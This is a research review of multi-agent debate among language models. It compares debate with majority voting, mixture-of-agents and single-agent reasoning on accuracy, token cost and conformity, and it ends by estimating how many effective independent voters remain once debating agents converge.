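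Qwen's accuracy on formal logic is an exception. It fell in every round, from 49.4% to 44.9%, 42.5%, 41.6% and 40.5%. If accuracy were a martingale, its average over 126 questions shouldn't change this much by chance. Even if every debate had ended with all five agents right or all five wrong, the standard error would be only about 4.5 points, and accuracy fell by 8.9. One unusual result is less surprising among 14, one for each model and test. Still, the steady decline looks more like a real tendency to abandon right answers than like chance.

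The plotted lines also begin after the first exchange, so they leave out the largest change, Qwen's drop from 81.4% to 54.0% on arithmetic. In the same exchange, Qwen's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 77.4% on GSM8K and changed by less than 2 points on each of the five multiple-choice tests. The theorem therefore describes Qwen fairly well on most multiple-choice questions but badly on maths. It does not allow for the harm that revision did there, whether through persuasion or formatting.

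A flat line can also mean that there was nothing to learn. A single Qwen agent scored 47.7% on HH-RLHF, where guessing between the two options would score about 50%.

### Similar models and the majority opinion

An earlier proof reaches a less neutral conclusion. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, assume that a model answers by inferring some underlying idea from the text in front of it, which they call a latent concept. For a sum, the concept might be the correct rule for multiplication or a mistaken one. The weight of a concept is

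its prior probability × how well it fits the question × how well it fits reply 1 × how well it fits reply 2 × …

Each reply multiplies the weight on a concept, so repeated replies can outweigh the question. Suppose the question alone makes the right concept ten times as likely as a wrong one, and each reply based on the wrong concept is 1.5 times as likely under that concept as under the right one. Five such replies multiply the odds of the wrong concept by 1.5⁵ = 7.6, which is not enough to outweigh the question. Six multiply them by 11.4, so the agent switches to the wrong concept.

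Estornell and Liu derive three results from this formula:

- As a group of identical models grows, the chance that a further round changes the concept they find most likely approaches zero.
- As more replies share a concept, that concept alone comes to determine the next answer, and the other replies and the question itself stop mattering.
- The more agents share a misconception, the lower the expected accuracy at the end of the debate.

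The first two results apply to very large groups, so they give no exact prediction for five agents. To see what happens in a small group, Estornell and Liu gave agents eleven replies and varied how many of them contained a randomly chosen answer. GPT-3.5, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, all now old models, became more likely to repeat that answer as its share of the replies grew.

The formula treats each reply as new evidence, although copies of one model tend to repeat the same mistake for the same reason. A careful reader would give these repeated replies less weight. If agents don't, a debate among similar models ends with the answer most of them started with, which a vote would have found without debate.

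Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, nevertheless prove that debate can beat a majority vote. They disagree with Choi and colleagues because they start from different assumptions. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), Hu and colleagues also model debate as inference about latent concepts, but they assume that a correct answer is present at the start. Their result concerns when a group can use that answer, whereas Choi and colleagues assume that agents cannot recognise a correct answer.

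### Debates with a hint about the right answer

Choi and colleagues also tried to break the martingale. In their oracle variant, an agent that gives the correct answer in any round keeps it for the rest of the debate, while the others go on revising, so the number of correct agents can never fall. For Qwen, this raised average accuracy after five rounds from about 71% to 82.9%, and accuracy on formal logic from 50.0% to 68.3%.

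This method can't be used on real questions because it requires the answer key. It also preserves lucky guesses, so its score isn't a reliable estimate of what better arguments could achieve. On arithmetic, it still scored only 94%, against 99% for the plain vote. This may be because debate leads agents with different wrong answers to agree on one. If two of five agents are right and the other three each give a different wrong answer, the right answer wins the vote. If those three then agree on one wrong answer, the right answer loses by three votes to two, even though both right agents have kept it.

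Two practical variants use the majority answer instead of the answer key. In "Conformist", an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. In "Follower", each agent adopts the majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise writes a new one. After five rounds with Qwen, Conformist averaged 75.2% and Follower 75.8%, about 4 to 5 points above ordinary debate. After two rounds, Follower averaged 76.3%, a gain of 3.0 points, but 2.3 of those points came from arithmetic.

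Neither variant's average reached the vote's 76.9% after any number of rounds. This is expected because the hint they rely on is itself a vote. Both variants preserve the majority's answer, which keeps a correct answer from being lost to further revision that could change it, but also keeps a wrong answer in place.

### Diverse answers and calibrated confidence

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for information that a vote doesn't already contain. They also used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, ran debates among five agents over five rounds, and made two changes.

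One approach is to start from more varied answers. The model writes ten answers, and a program picks five with as many different answers among them as possible. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 hadn't worked. At 1.2, Qwen sometimes wrote its reasoning in Chinese or Korean but still reached the same answer. With the selection, the share of questions on which at least one of the five starting answers was right rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. Qwen's increase is surprisingly large, given that the average number of different answers rose only from 1.45 to 1.61.

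Variety among the starting answers does not indicate which one is right, and selecting for it could harm a debate whose agents only count answers. If seven of the ten answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, the program picks all three wrong ones and at most two right ones. A vote over all ten would have been correct, but the debate now starts with a majority of wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues' proof that variety helps assumes that debates with more varied starting answers succeed at least as often. In a case like this one, that assumption holds only if the agents can recognise the right answer.

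The other change is that each agent states a confidence from 0 to 10. In the proof, an answer then adds to the counts in proportion to its confidence instead of always adding 1. Suppose the earlier agent, with counts of 3 and 2, reads three right answers with a confidence of 0.8 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and two wrong ones with 0.4. Its belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 5.4/8.2 = 66%. If the two confidence values are swapped, its belief falls to 4.2/7.8 = 54%. Zhu and colleagues prove that the belief tends to rise over the rounds if confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones.

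Models don't reliably satisfy that condition, so Zhu and colleagues trained them to. They rewarded high confidence in correct answers and low confidence in wrong ones. In a later stage, they also rewarded models for giving the correct final answer after reading the others' replies. The training therefore used the answer key, which the oracle variant had used during the debate itself.

Averaged over six benchmarks, counting MMLU as one, the results were:

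| Average accuracy in % | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Majority vote | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Debate with diverse starting answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| The same, with training for correct answers only | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Diverse starting answers and trained confidence | 76.0 | 70.8 |

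This confirms that ordinary debate does worse than a vote, but it also shows that an improved debate can beat the vote. Starting from diverse answers raised debate's accuracy by 4.6 points for Qwen and 2.8 for Llama without any training, which is hard to explain if agents only count answers. However, the lead over the vote was small, and the debates' starting answers were chosen from ten candidates.

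Confidence ratings seem to help beyond what agents gain from training on correctness. When the starting answers were diverse, agents trained on both confidence and correctness scored higher than agents trained on correctness alone, by 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. The benefit also extended to tests not used in training. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the full method scored 36.1% with Qwen and 35.2% with Llama, compared with 33.5% and 29.0% for the vote.

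It is less clear that the agents needed to discuss anything. During training, they stopped responding to each other's reasoning and wrote only a final answer. Zhu and colleagues then added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think", which encourages text that sounds like a discussion but doesn't ensure that the agents respond to each other's reasoning. They also compared the trained debaters only with a vote among untrained models. If the trained models' confidence predicts whether they are correct, they could answer separately and have their votes weighted by confidence. The published results don't show whether debate would beat such a vote.

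## Debate compared with independent samples at the same cost

In Choi and colleagues' experiments, a vote over independent answers beat debates that generated at least three times as many answers. With an equal budget, the vote would include more answers and be harder to beat. If debate does no better than a vote over the same number of answers, its advantage over a single agent comes from generating more answers, not from the discussion.

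In the method's first year, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) found in *Should we be going MAD?* that debate did not reliably beat self-consistency, although it could after they tuned its settings. Soon afterwards, Wang and colleagues found that one well-prompted agent did nearly as well as a discussion among several.

### Answers, tokens and time

Comparing methods by their number of answers ignores the text that debating agents read. Suppose a question has 100 tokens and each answer has 300. Nine independent samples process 9 × (100 + 300) = 3,600 tokens. A debate among three agents over three rounds also produces nine answers, but each agent's second prompt contains the question and all three first answers, or 1,000 tokens. Its third prompt also contains the three second answers, for 1,900 tokens. Including the new answers, the three rounds process 1,200, 3,900 and 6,600 tokens. This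 adds up to 11,700, or 3.25 times as many as the independent samples.

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) found that debates with three agents and three rounds processed 3.4 times as many tokens as nine independent samples, although both methods wrote about the same amount. The debates took only 1.6 times as long, because a model reads a whole prompt at once but writes one token at a time. A debate and a vote with the same number of answers can therefore differ in tokens and time.

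*Think More or Read More?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect debate to lose when the number of tokens is fixed. An agent that reads messages of *m* tokens from each of *n* − 1 others has (*n* − 1)*m* fewer tokens for its own reasoning. If longer reasoning makes an answer more likely to be right, a vote over independent answers is at least as accurate as the debate. Debate can win only if the messages let an agent reach a higher accuracy than it could by reasoning alone for any length of time.

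Methods with the same token limit can use very different numbers of tokens. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) capped each method at 960 tokens per question. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, the typical vote over three samples used between 26 and 117 tokens, depending on the model, while the typical debate used 422 to 518. Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.7% there with debate and 40.3% with the vote, but debate used far more tokens. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the same model scored 60.7% with debate and 83.3% with the vote. The limit may have hurt debate on GSM8K, since each debater had only 192 tokens for its first solution.

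### The 23-model study

Ferreira and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with 23 open models from eleven developers. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters, and all are well behind the current frontier. On each test, every model answered the same 100 questions alone, in a three-round debate among three copies, and by a vote over nine samples.

| Average accuracy in % | One agent | Vote over nine samples | Debate | Debate with personas |
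| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 88.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 69.9 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 75.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 73.9 |

Most models already scored close to 100% on arithmetic. On GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, debate gained 3.3 to 6.6 points over a single agent. But a vote among independent samples gained about as much on GSM8K and MMLU, and it beat debate by 2.3 points on CommonsenseQA, the only significant difference between the two methods.

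Some of the gain over one agent may come from giving the scoring program an answer it can read, rather than from better reasoning. Llama-3.2-3B scored 17% on MMLU alone, 45% with the vote and 49% with debate. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the program probably could not read many of the single agent's answers. A group has more chances to produce a readable one.

For biographies, the study also adds the sampling baseline that the 2023 experiment lacked. Judge models rated 55.6% of the checkable claims correct after debate, compared with 54.6% for one agent and 64.6% for nine independent biographies. The last figure is less impressive than it looks because it pools the claims of nine separate texts, which a reader would still have to turn into one biography.

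Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange. Ten teams of different models averaged 84.6% with a vote over their first answers, 87.2% after reading each other's answers once (round two), and 87.4% after doing so again (round three). The averages after the fourth and fifth rounds were 87.5% and 87.0%. The third round added 0.2 points here, although it uses more than half of the debate's tokens in the example above.

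### Transcripts that did not fit

The first version of these results looked worse for debate because Ferreira and colleagues had run some reasoning models with context windows that were too small, at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. A context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, including both the prompt and the reply. Three agents that each write 10,000 tokens per round fill about 30,000 tokens in one round and 90,000 in three, and these reasoning models write even more.

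When the debate transcript filled the context window, the model had no room to reply and returned an empty answer, which the scoring program marked wrong. This affected five models. In debates among seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B, at least 93% of the final answers were empty on three of the tests.

Before the correction, debate scored 1.84 points below the vote. Excluding the affected results reduced the gap to 0.30 points, and rerunning those debates with a 131,000-token window reduced it to 0.06. Almost all of the gap had come from debates that ran out of space. Readers can't rule out the same fault in a study that doesn't report how many answers were empty.

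A different fault favoured debate on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. The software limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 thinking tokens instead of 40,960. Independent samples often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, while debating agents could build on what the others had already worked out. Under this limit, debate led the vote over independent samples by 3.2 points. With the full 40,960 tokens, debate scored 54.3% and the vote scored 54.9%.

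Although the two methods tied, the typical debate wrote only 0.6 times as many tokens as the nine samples when the models had enough room to reason, because agents in later rounds started from existing solutions and finished sooner. Debate may therefore be less wasteful for models that reason at length, at least if writing tokens costs much more than reading them.

The additional tests may still have faults. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen3.5-9B scored 72% with a single answer but only 61% with a vote over nine samples. A vote should rarely do so much worse than a single answer if the program can read all the samples.

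### Personas that differ and answers that don't

Ferreira and colleagues set out to test whether debate works better when the agents reason differently from one another. They wrote 50 unusual personas, including a pirate captain, a Soviet-era bureaucrat and a Zen master who speaks in koans, and gave each agent one.

They measured a team's diversity by calculating the similarity between each pair of personas in the model's internal representations, then taking the determinant of the table of similarities. For two personas with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*², which is 0.19 for a similar pair (*s* = 0.9) and 0.99 for a dissimilar one (*s* = 0.1). For every model, they searched all 19,600 possible teams of three and tested eleven, from the least to the most diverse.

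Even the most diverse teams did worse than agents without personas, as the table above shows. The least diverse teams did worst, losing 4.3 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that playing any role reduces a small model's accuracy, and that varying the roles makes the loss slightly smaller.

That explanation fits the results, but the experiment is a weaker test of diversity than its design suggests. More diverse personas did not make the agents' first answers disagree more often, so a debate or vote had no wider spread of answers to use. The personas were also unrelated to the questions. In earlier experiments, roles such as doctor and mathematician slightly improved debates on exam questions, but Ferreira and colleagues did not test roles chosen to suit the task.

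### Eighty teams of different models

Ferreira and colleagues tested debate among different models, which should bring more real variety than one model playing several roles. They formed 80 teams of three models from different families and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine samples, three from each member. The debates averaged 88.4% and the votes 89.4%. The difference before rounding was 1.04 points (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61), and a repeat with new questions gave 0.93.

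The result depended on how strong the models were. Debate scored 0.44 points higher than voting in teams of three strong models, but 2.87 points lower in teams of one middling and two weak models. In larger teams of five agents using four different models, the two methods were about equal overall. Debate scored 2.8 points higher on MMLU when two of the five agents used the weakest model. This was its only significant win across 20 combinations of team type and test, while voting had five.

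Combining different models helped, but mostly through voting. On the knowledge tests, Ferreira and colleagues found 19 cases in which a debate among weaker models beat the team's best member by at least 10 points. In these cases, the debates gained 13.5 points on average, and voting among the same models gained 16.4.

### Repairs and losses

The same study contains good evidence that debate corrects mistakes that a vote over the same first answers could not. When most of the first answers were wrong, debate overturned the majority 63.7% of the time in mixed teams and 42.9% of the time in teams made up of copies of one model.

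Even so, debate can have a lower average accuracy than independent sampling, because most majorities are right to begin with. Suppose the first majority is right on 85 of 100 questions. If debate corrects 9 of the 15 wrong majorities (60%) and spoils 7 of the 85 right ones (about 8%), accuracy rises by only two points, to 87%. If six more independent samples would have raised the vote's accuracy to 88%, debate is the less accurate method.

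Across the study, agents changed wrong answers to right ones in 7.6% of cases and right answers to wrong ones in 4.0%. Debate therefore improved on the agents' first answers overall, but so did independent sampling.

Hu and colleagues found that debate's gains and losses against voting cancelled out even more closely. With Llama 3.1 8B on 300 MuSiQue questions, only debate was right on 47 and only the vote was right on 37. With Ministral 3 8B, the counts were 27 and 33. A perfect rule for choosing between the two methods on each question would have raised Llama's accuracy from 43.7% with debate alone to 56.0%.

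Their best practical rule, to debate only when all three samples disagreed, reached 45.0%, a gain small enough to be chance. It missed most of the useful debates. Of Llama's 47 gains, 17 came on questions where all three samples had given the same wrong answer and 14 where two had agreed. (The paper's summary says that 66% of the gains followed unanimous votes, but its table gives 36%. The 66% matches both groups together.)

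### The case for mixing models

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, criticised debate and proposed mixed teams of models as the remedy. They tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two Llama 3.1 models. No method significantly beat a single agent told to think step by step in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

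That comparison put the original debate method at a disadvantage because its prompts did not ask for step-by-step thinking. GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% on MMLU with neither debate nor that instruction, 74.7% with debate alone, and 80.7% with the instruction alone. Adding the instruction to the debate prompts also improved debate's results, so its absence explains part of debate's deficit.

The mixed version chose GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B at random for each agent response. With this mix, the original debate method averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% when all the agents used GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% when they all used Llama. Most of the improvement came on questions that only one of the two single-model debates had answered correctly.

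Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the mixed debate scored 5.8% better than the average of the two models working alone with the step-by-step instruction. But someone with access to both models could use the better one, GPT-4o-mini, which averaged 77.0% alone, slightly more than the mixed debate. On the seven benchmarks that allow a vote, the mixed debate averaged 80.0% and a vote over GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 80.4%. The experiment didn't include a vote over samples from both models, so it can't separate the benefit of mixing models from the benefit of debate.

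### Mixture-of-agents and the best single model

Models can also build on each other's answers without a conversation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, arranged models in layers. The models in the first layer answer separately. Those in each later layer read all the previous layer's answers and write new ones, and a final model, the aggregator, combines the last set into one reply. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge based on GPT-4 compares replies to ordinary requests, their mixture of open models scored 65.1% and GPT-4 Omni scored 57.5%.

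*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Mixture-of-Agents improves answers because it combines different models. Its alternative, Self-MoA, replaced the answers of six models with six samples from the best of them, WizardLM-2, and kept the same aggregator. Self-MoA scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the mixed version in the paper's own test.

Li and colleagues tested about 70 combinations of models and temperatures on each of three tests. Results improved with both the average accuracy and the diversity of the answers, but accuracy mattered more. On MATH, a rise of one standard deviation in accuracy was associated with a gain of 4.7 points, compared with 2.8 points for the same rise in diversity. Adding a weaker model increases diversity but lowers average accuracy, so it can make the results worse.

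Self-MoA also depends on knowing which model is best, which users may not know. Across exam questions, code and maths, it averaged 3.8% better than mixtures when it could use the best model for each test. When it had to use one model for all three, it scored 59.7% and the best mixture scored 60.0%. After Li and colleagues combined 30 samples from one model on MMLU, adding an equally good second model raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adding one that was 5 points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

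A formula in Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), *Hear Both Sides*, helps explain why more samples from one model eventually stop helping. If *N* estimates are equally good and every pair has correlation *ρ*, their average is as precise as that of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. With *ρ* = 0.5, nine estimates are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of further estimates can bring this above 2. The formula is for averages of numbers, so it is only a guide to votes.

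Nguyen and colleagues used the idea to improve debate between copies of one model. After each round, a filter passed on only answers that disagreed with each other and with the majority. Debate with this filter and information about the agents' confidence and the last vote beat a majority vote for all four small models they tested, by 1.1 to 5.9 points on average. They followed Choi and colleagues' evaluation procedure. If their majority vote also counted only the agents' first answers, it used less computation than the debate.

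### Budgets at which several agents win

The best evidence for multi-agent methods at equal compute comes from Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They measured compute as estimated computing time, including the time needed to load the model's weights. Llama 3.1 70B answered 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, using up to about 20 times the computing time of one answer on each.

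A single answer was right 64.3% of the time. The best result from voting was 68.7%, with ten samples. Debate reached 70.0% with four agents and two rounds, and a mixture-of-agents reached 71.4% with five agents and four layers. All the agents used the same model, so the gain did not come from mixing models. Wunderlich and colleagues suggest that the mixture kept improving because its agents read only the previous layer's output, while a debate's transcript grows with every round.

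Debate's lead over the vote is 13 questions out of 1,000, or 1.3 percentage points, and each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. The margin for the difference should be somewhat smaller, since all methods answered the same questions, but Wunderlich and colleagues don't report it. They also compare the best result of each method, which gave debate and the mixture more chances of a lucky high score, because each had two settings to vary and the vote had one. The mixture's lead of 27 questions is more convincing, and the advantage of multi-agent methods also appeared on a second benchmark.

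In the 23-model study, debate scored 60.8% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 62.8% for the vote. Differences between the two studies could explain this. Ferreira and colleagues averaged results over many weaker models and always used three rounds, while Wunderlich and colleagues got their best debate results with two. Wunderlich and colleagues also had the model choose among the listed options at the end of every method, so an unreadable reply could not count against debate.

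Even in their results, the choice of method depends on the budget. They recommend the vote for budgets up to about three times the cost of one answer. Using a better model, where available, helped more than any of these methods. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama stayed below 53% however they combined its answers.

### One agent with the whole thinking budget

For reasoning models, debate can also be compared with a single agent that thinks for longer. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent the same total budget of thinking tokens as a team. In their debates, two agents answered, criticised each other and passed everything to a third, which wrote the final answer. The questions, from MuSiQue and FRAMES, required several linked facts. They averaged results across Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version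 of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent, % correct | Debate, % correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 |

Debate was the most consistent of the five team designs, but it won clearly only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. At 5,000 tokens and above, the difference was negligible.

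Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If *Y* is the right answer, *C* everything the single agent can see and *M* the messages that a team derives from it, then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The theorem limits an ideal reasoner, however, and language models are not ideal. The expression 12 + 15 × 21 already contains all the information needed for its answer, and a model can still get it wrong and benefit from a second attempt.

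The theory predicts that teams should do better when a single agent has trouble using its context. To test this, Tran and Kiela replaced random words in the text. A single Qwen3-30B agent did better with 30% of the words replaced, but a team working through the problem in steps did clearly better at 70%. They did not test debate this way.

Debate did best with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where it scored 47.0% and the single agent scored 41.9%, both with a limit of 5,000 tokens. But Gemini did not use its full thinking allowance, and a team of agents produced more visible reasoning than a single agent under the same limit because it made several calls. A prompt that encouraged the single agent to think for longer raised its score to 45.5%, so much of debate's lead probably came from extra thinking. The experiment did not include majority voting. The closest equivalent was independent agents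 with a judge that picked one answer.

### From small models to frontier models

Ferreira and colleagues used small models partly because the strongest ones make too few mistakes on these tests for debate to correct. Small models also make it affordable to run thousands of controls. The lessons about method should apply to larger models too, because agents of any size have to read each other's answers, and their transcripts can exceed any context window. With models of any size, a gain over a single agent is weak evidence for debate unless debate is also compared with a vote among independent samples on the same budget.

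It is harder to predict whether debate itself would do better, because that depends on how well agents judge each other's arguments, and stronger models may be better at this. The small advantage of debate in all-strong teams supports this possibility, as does the finding that personas reduce the performance of more capable models less. However, Tran and Kiela compared several generations of Gemini without a limit on thinking and found that stronger models improved both the single agent and the step-by-step team, with the single agent usually still slightly ahead.

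None of these experiments included a model close to the frontier of late 2026. A fair test would need questions that such a model often gets wrong and a very large context window. On GPQA, three small reasoning models with full thinking budgets produced prompts of 100,000 to 112,000 tokens by the third round, which nearly filled the largest window that Ferreira and colleagues could provide.

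## What agreement after a debate is worth as evidence

Agreement among agents is good evidence that they are right if they reached their answers separately. Suppose three agents independently choose between two answers, and each is right 70% of the time. All three are right on 34.3% of questions and all three are wrong on 2.7%, so a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. If two of the agents copy the third, every answer is unanimous but only 70% are right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how this can happen in a debate when one early, confident and wrong message spreads through the group and produces many votes that all depend on it.

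Debating agents read each other's answers, so they may agree because they reached the same answer independently or because some adopted the answers of others. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (October 2026), Batra, Thukral and colleagues measured how independent the agents' answers remain after a debate.

### Revising with and without the others

Batra and colleagues compiled 2,400 questions, split evenly among knowledge and reasoning, values and moral judgement, and safety, such as whether to refuse a request. Reference answers exist for 1,700 of them. The reference answer for "Bats are blind" is "false", and for "How do I crack open a beer?" it is to help rather than refuse. The other 700, which include moral dilemmas and policy questions, have no reference answer, so researchers can use them to tell whether an agent changed its mind but not whether it should have.

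Each debate used three copies of one small open model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B), all far weaker than current frontier models. The agents answered separately and then debated for three rounds. In the reflection control, each agent saw only its own latest reply and revised it for the same number of rounds. Both groups wrote twelve answers per question, so a difference between them should come from reading the other agents' replies rather than from extra attempts.

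Without a control in which agents reflect alone, it is easy to overestimate the other agents' influence. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), agents that only reflected changed their answers to MMLU-Pro exam questions in 37% of cases. The figure was 47% when they saw the other agents' answers and 51% when they also saw the reasoning. Most of the changes in the debate could therefore have happened without the other agents.

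Reflection is an imperfect control for debate because its prompts are shorter. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) controlled for this by having agents read replies that were similar in length but belonged to other questions. On maths problems, this irrelevant text had about the same effect as reflection. Reconsidering alone raised accuracy by up to 18 points, and debate came within 3 points of that. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that in teams of identical models, the gain people usually attribute to debate comes from reconsidering the question.

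Batra and colleagues followed the procedure of Choi and colleagues but let agents write 2,048 tokens instead of 512. With a 512-token limit, Qwen3.5-9B reached the limit before giving its final answer in 28% to 50% of replies. This makes it more plausible that cut-off replies contributed to debate's poor maths scores in Choi and colleagues' experiment, although that experiment used an older Qwen model that may write less.

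### A little more accuracy and more shared errors

The main results cover questions with a reference answer and a fixed set of options, on which every agent gave a readable answer.

| % of questions | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of a vote over the first answers | 88.0 | 77.3 | not reported |
| Accuracy after debate | 89.2 | 77.8 | not reported |
| Difference in points | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
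| Wrong unanimity after reflection | 6.6 | 11.8 | not reported |
| Wrong unanimity after debate | 9.8 | 19.2 | not reported |
| Difference in points (before rounding) | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |

Debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point with Qwen and Gemma. The half-point gain with Llama could be due to chance. Including unreadable answers in the comparison would have raised the gain to about three points, but only because more answers were unreadable before the debate than after it.

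Even the one-point gain comes from a comparison that favors debate. The vote counts three answers while the debate produces twelve, although Batra and colleagues call the vote "compute-matched". A vote over twelve independent answers might have done as well as debate. Reflection also produces twelve answers, and debate's accuracy advantage over it was inconclusive for Qwen and Gemma. The advantage was larger for Llama, mainly because Llama became less accurate when it reflected.

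The increase in unanimous wrong answers was more consistent. It appeared with all three models, and for Qwen and Llama in all three kinds of question. When Llama agents answered knowledge questions, all three agreed on a wrong answer 11.0% of the time after reflection and 22.9% after debate.

These figures also limit how much a user can learn from a unanimous answer. With Qwen, 10.8% of the group's answers were wrong after the debate, and 9.8% were both wrong and unanimous, so all three agents agreed on about nine in ten of the wrong answers. Even if every right answer was unanimous too, only 90.1% of unanimous answers would be right (89.2 / 99.0), compared with 89.2% of all answers. With Llama, at most 80.2% of unanimous answers would be right, compared with 77.8% of all answers.

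Most of this agreement came from the majority winning over the remaining agent. When the first answers split two to one, the agents ended up unanimous 2.1 to 2.7 times as often in debate as in reflection. In 73% to 83% of the debates that went from a split to unanimity, the agents settled on the original majority's answer. With Qwen, that share was 76% whether the final answer was right or wrong, so the original majority prevailing was no help in judging the answer. With Llama, the share was 64% when the final answer was right and 80% when it was wrong, so a minority winning over the others was a mildly good sign that the answer was right.

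Debate also seldom corrected a wrong first majority. In these cases, all three agents ended on the majority's wrong answer 76% of the time for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama after reflection. At most 24% of the debating groups could therefore have corrected themselves, fewer than the 43% that Ferreira and colleagues found in their teams of identical models.

The first answers are therefore the place to look for disagreement. In the debates in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), one round removed almost all disagreement, and by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. A verification vote corrected errors when held before the debate but had no effect when held afterwards, because it relied on disagreement that no longer existed.

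### How many independent voters remain

The number of effective independent voters puts a figure on this loss. Give each agent a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose these scores have variance *v* and every pair of agents has correlation *ρ*. The sum of three scores has a variance of 3*v* from the agents themselves and 2*ρv* from each of the three pairs, or 3*v* + 6*ρv*. Dividing the sum by 3 to get the average score divides its variance by 9:

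(3*v* + 6*ρv*) / 9 = *v*(1 + 2*ρ*) / 3.

The average of *n* independent scores has variance *v*/*n*. The two are equal when

*n* = 3 / (1 + 2*ρ*).

This is the three-agent case of the formula that Nguyen and colleagues used. If the agents' errors are unrelated, *ρ* is 0 and the three agents count as three voters. If *ρ* is 0.25, they count as 3 / 1.5 = 2. If the agents are always right or wrong together, *ρ* is 1 and they count as one.

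Batra and colleagues extended the debates to twelve rounds on 600 of the questions. On those where the agents had initially disagreed, three debaters ended up equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, depending on the model, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.90 to 0.97. Three agents that reflected for twelve rounds instead were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10 independent voters, a correlation of about 0.21 to 0.38. By the twelfth round, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflecting groups.

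Selecting questions on which the agents initially disagree makes the contrast larger. Three agents that disagree cannot all be right, so the selection removes every question that all three answered correctly, which lowers the correlation measured at the start. It also leaves few questions, with only about 45 per model behind the twelve-round figures for unanimous wrong answers. With Qwen, 40.0% of these groups agreed on a wrong answer after debate and 20.9% after reflection, but the margins of error overlap.

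Across all the questions with reference answers, three copies of a model amounted to 1.07 effective voters after three rounds of debate, whichever model was used. After three rounds of reflection, in which the copies don't communicate, they amounted to 1.27 to 1.62, depending on the model. So the copies are far from three independent voters even without communicating, and debate removes most of the independence they have.

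The effective number of voters doesn't determine how often a majority is right. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, explains that a correlation describes pairs of voters, while a vote among three also depends on how often all three are right together. In the earlier example, three voters are each right 70% of the time and give identical answers on a random half of the questions. Their correlation is 0.5, they count as 1.5 voters, and their majority is right 74.2% of the time. Now suppose instead that they always vote separately but some questions are harder for all of them. With the same accuracy and correlation, the statistical model in *Unanimously Bullish* gives a majority that is right only 71.4% of the time. The difference is small when the correlation is close to 0 or 1. The trading signals had a correlation of 0.96, or 1.03 effective voters,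 and their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single signal. A majority of independent signals would have been right 64.9% of the time.

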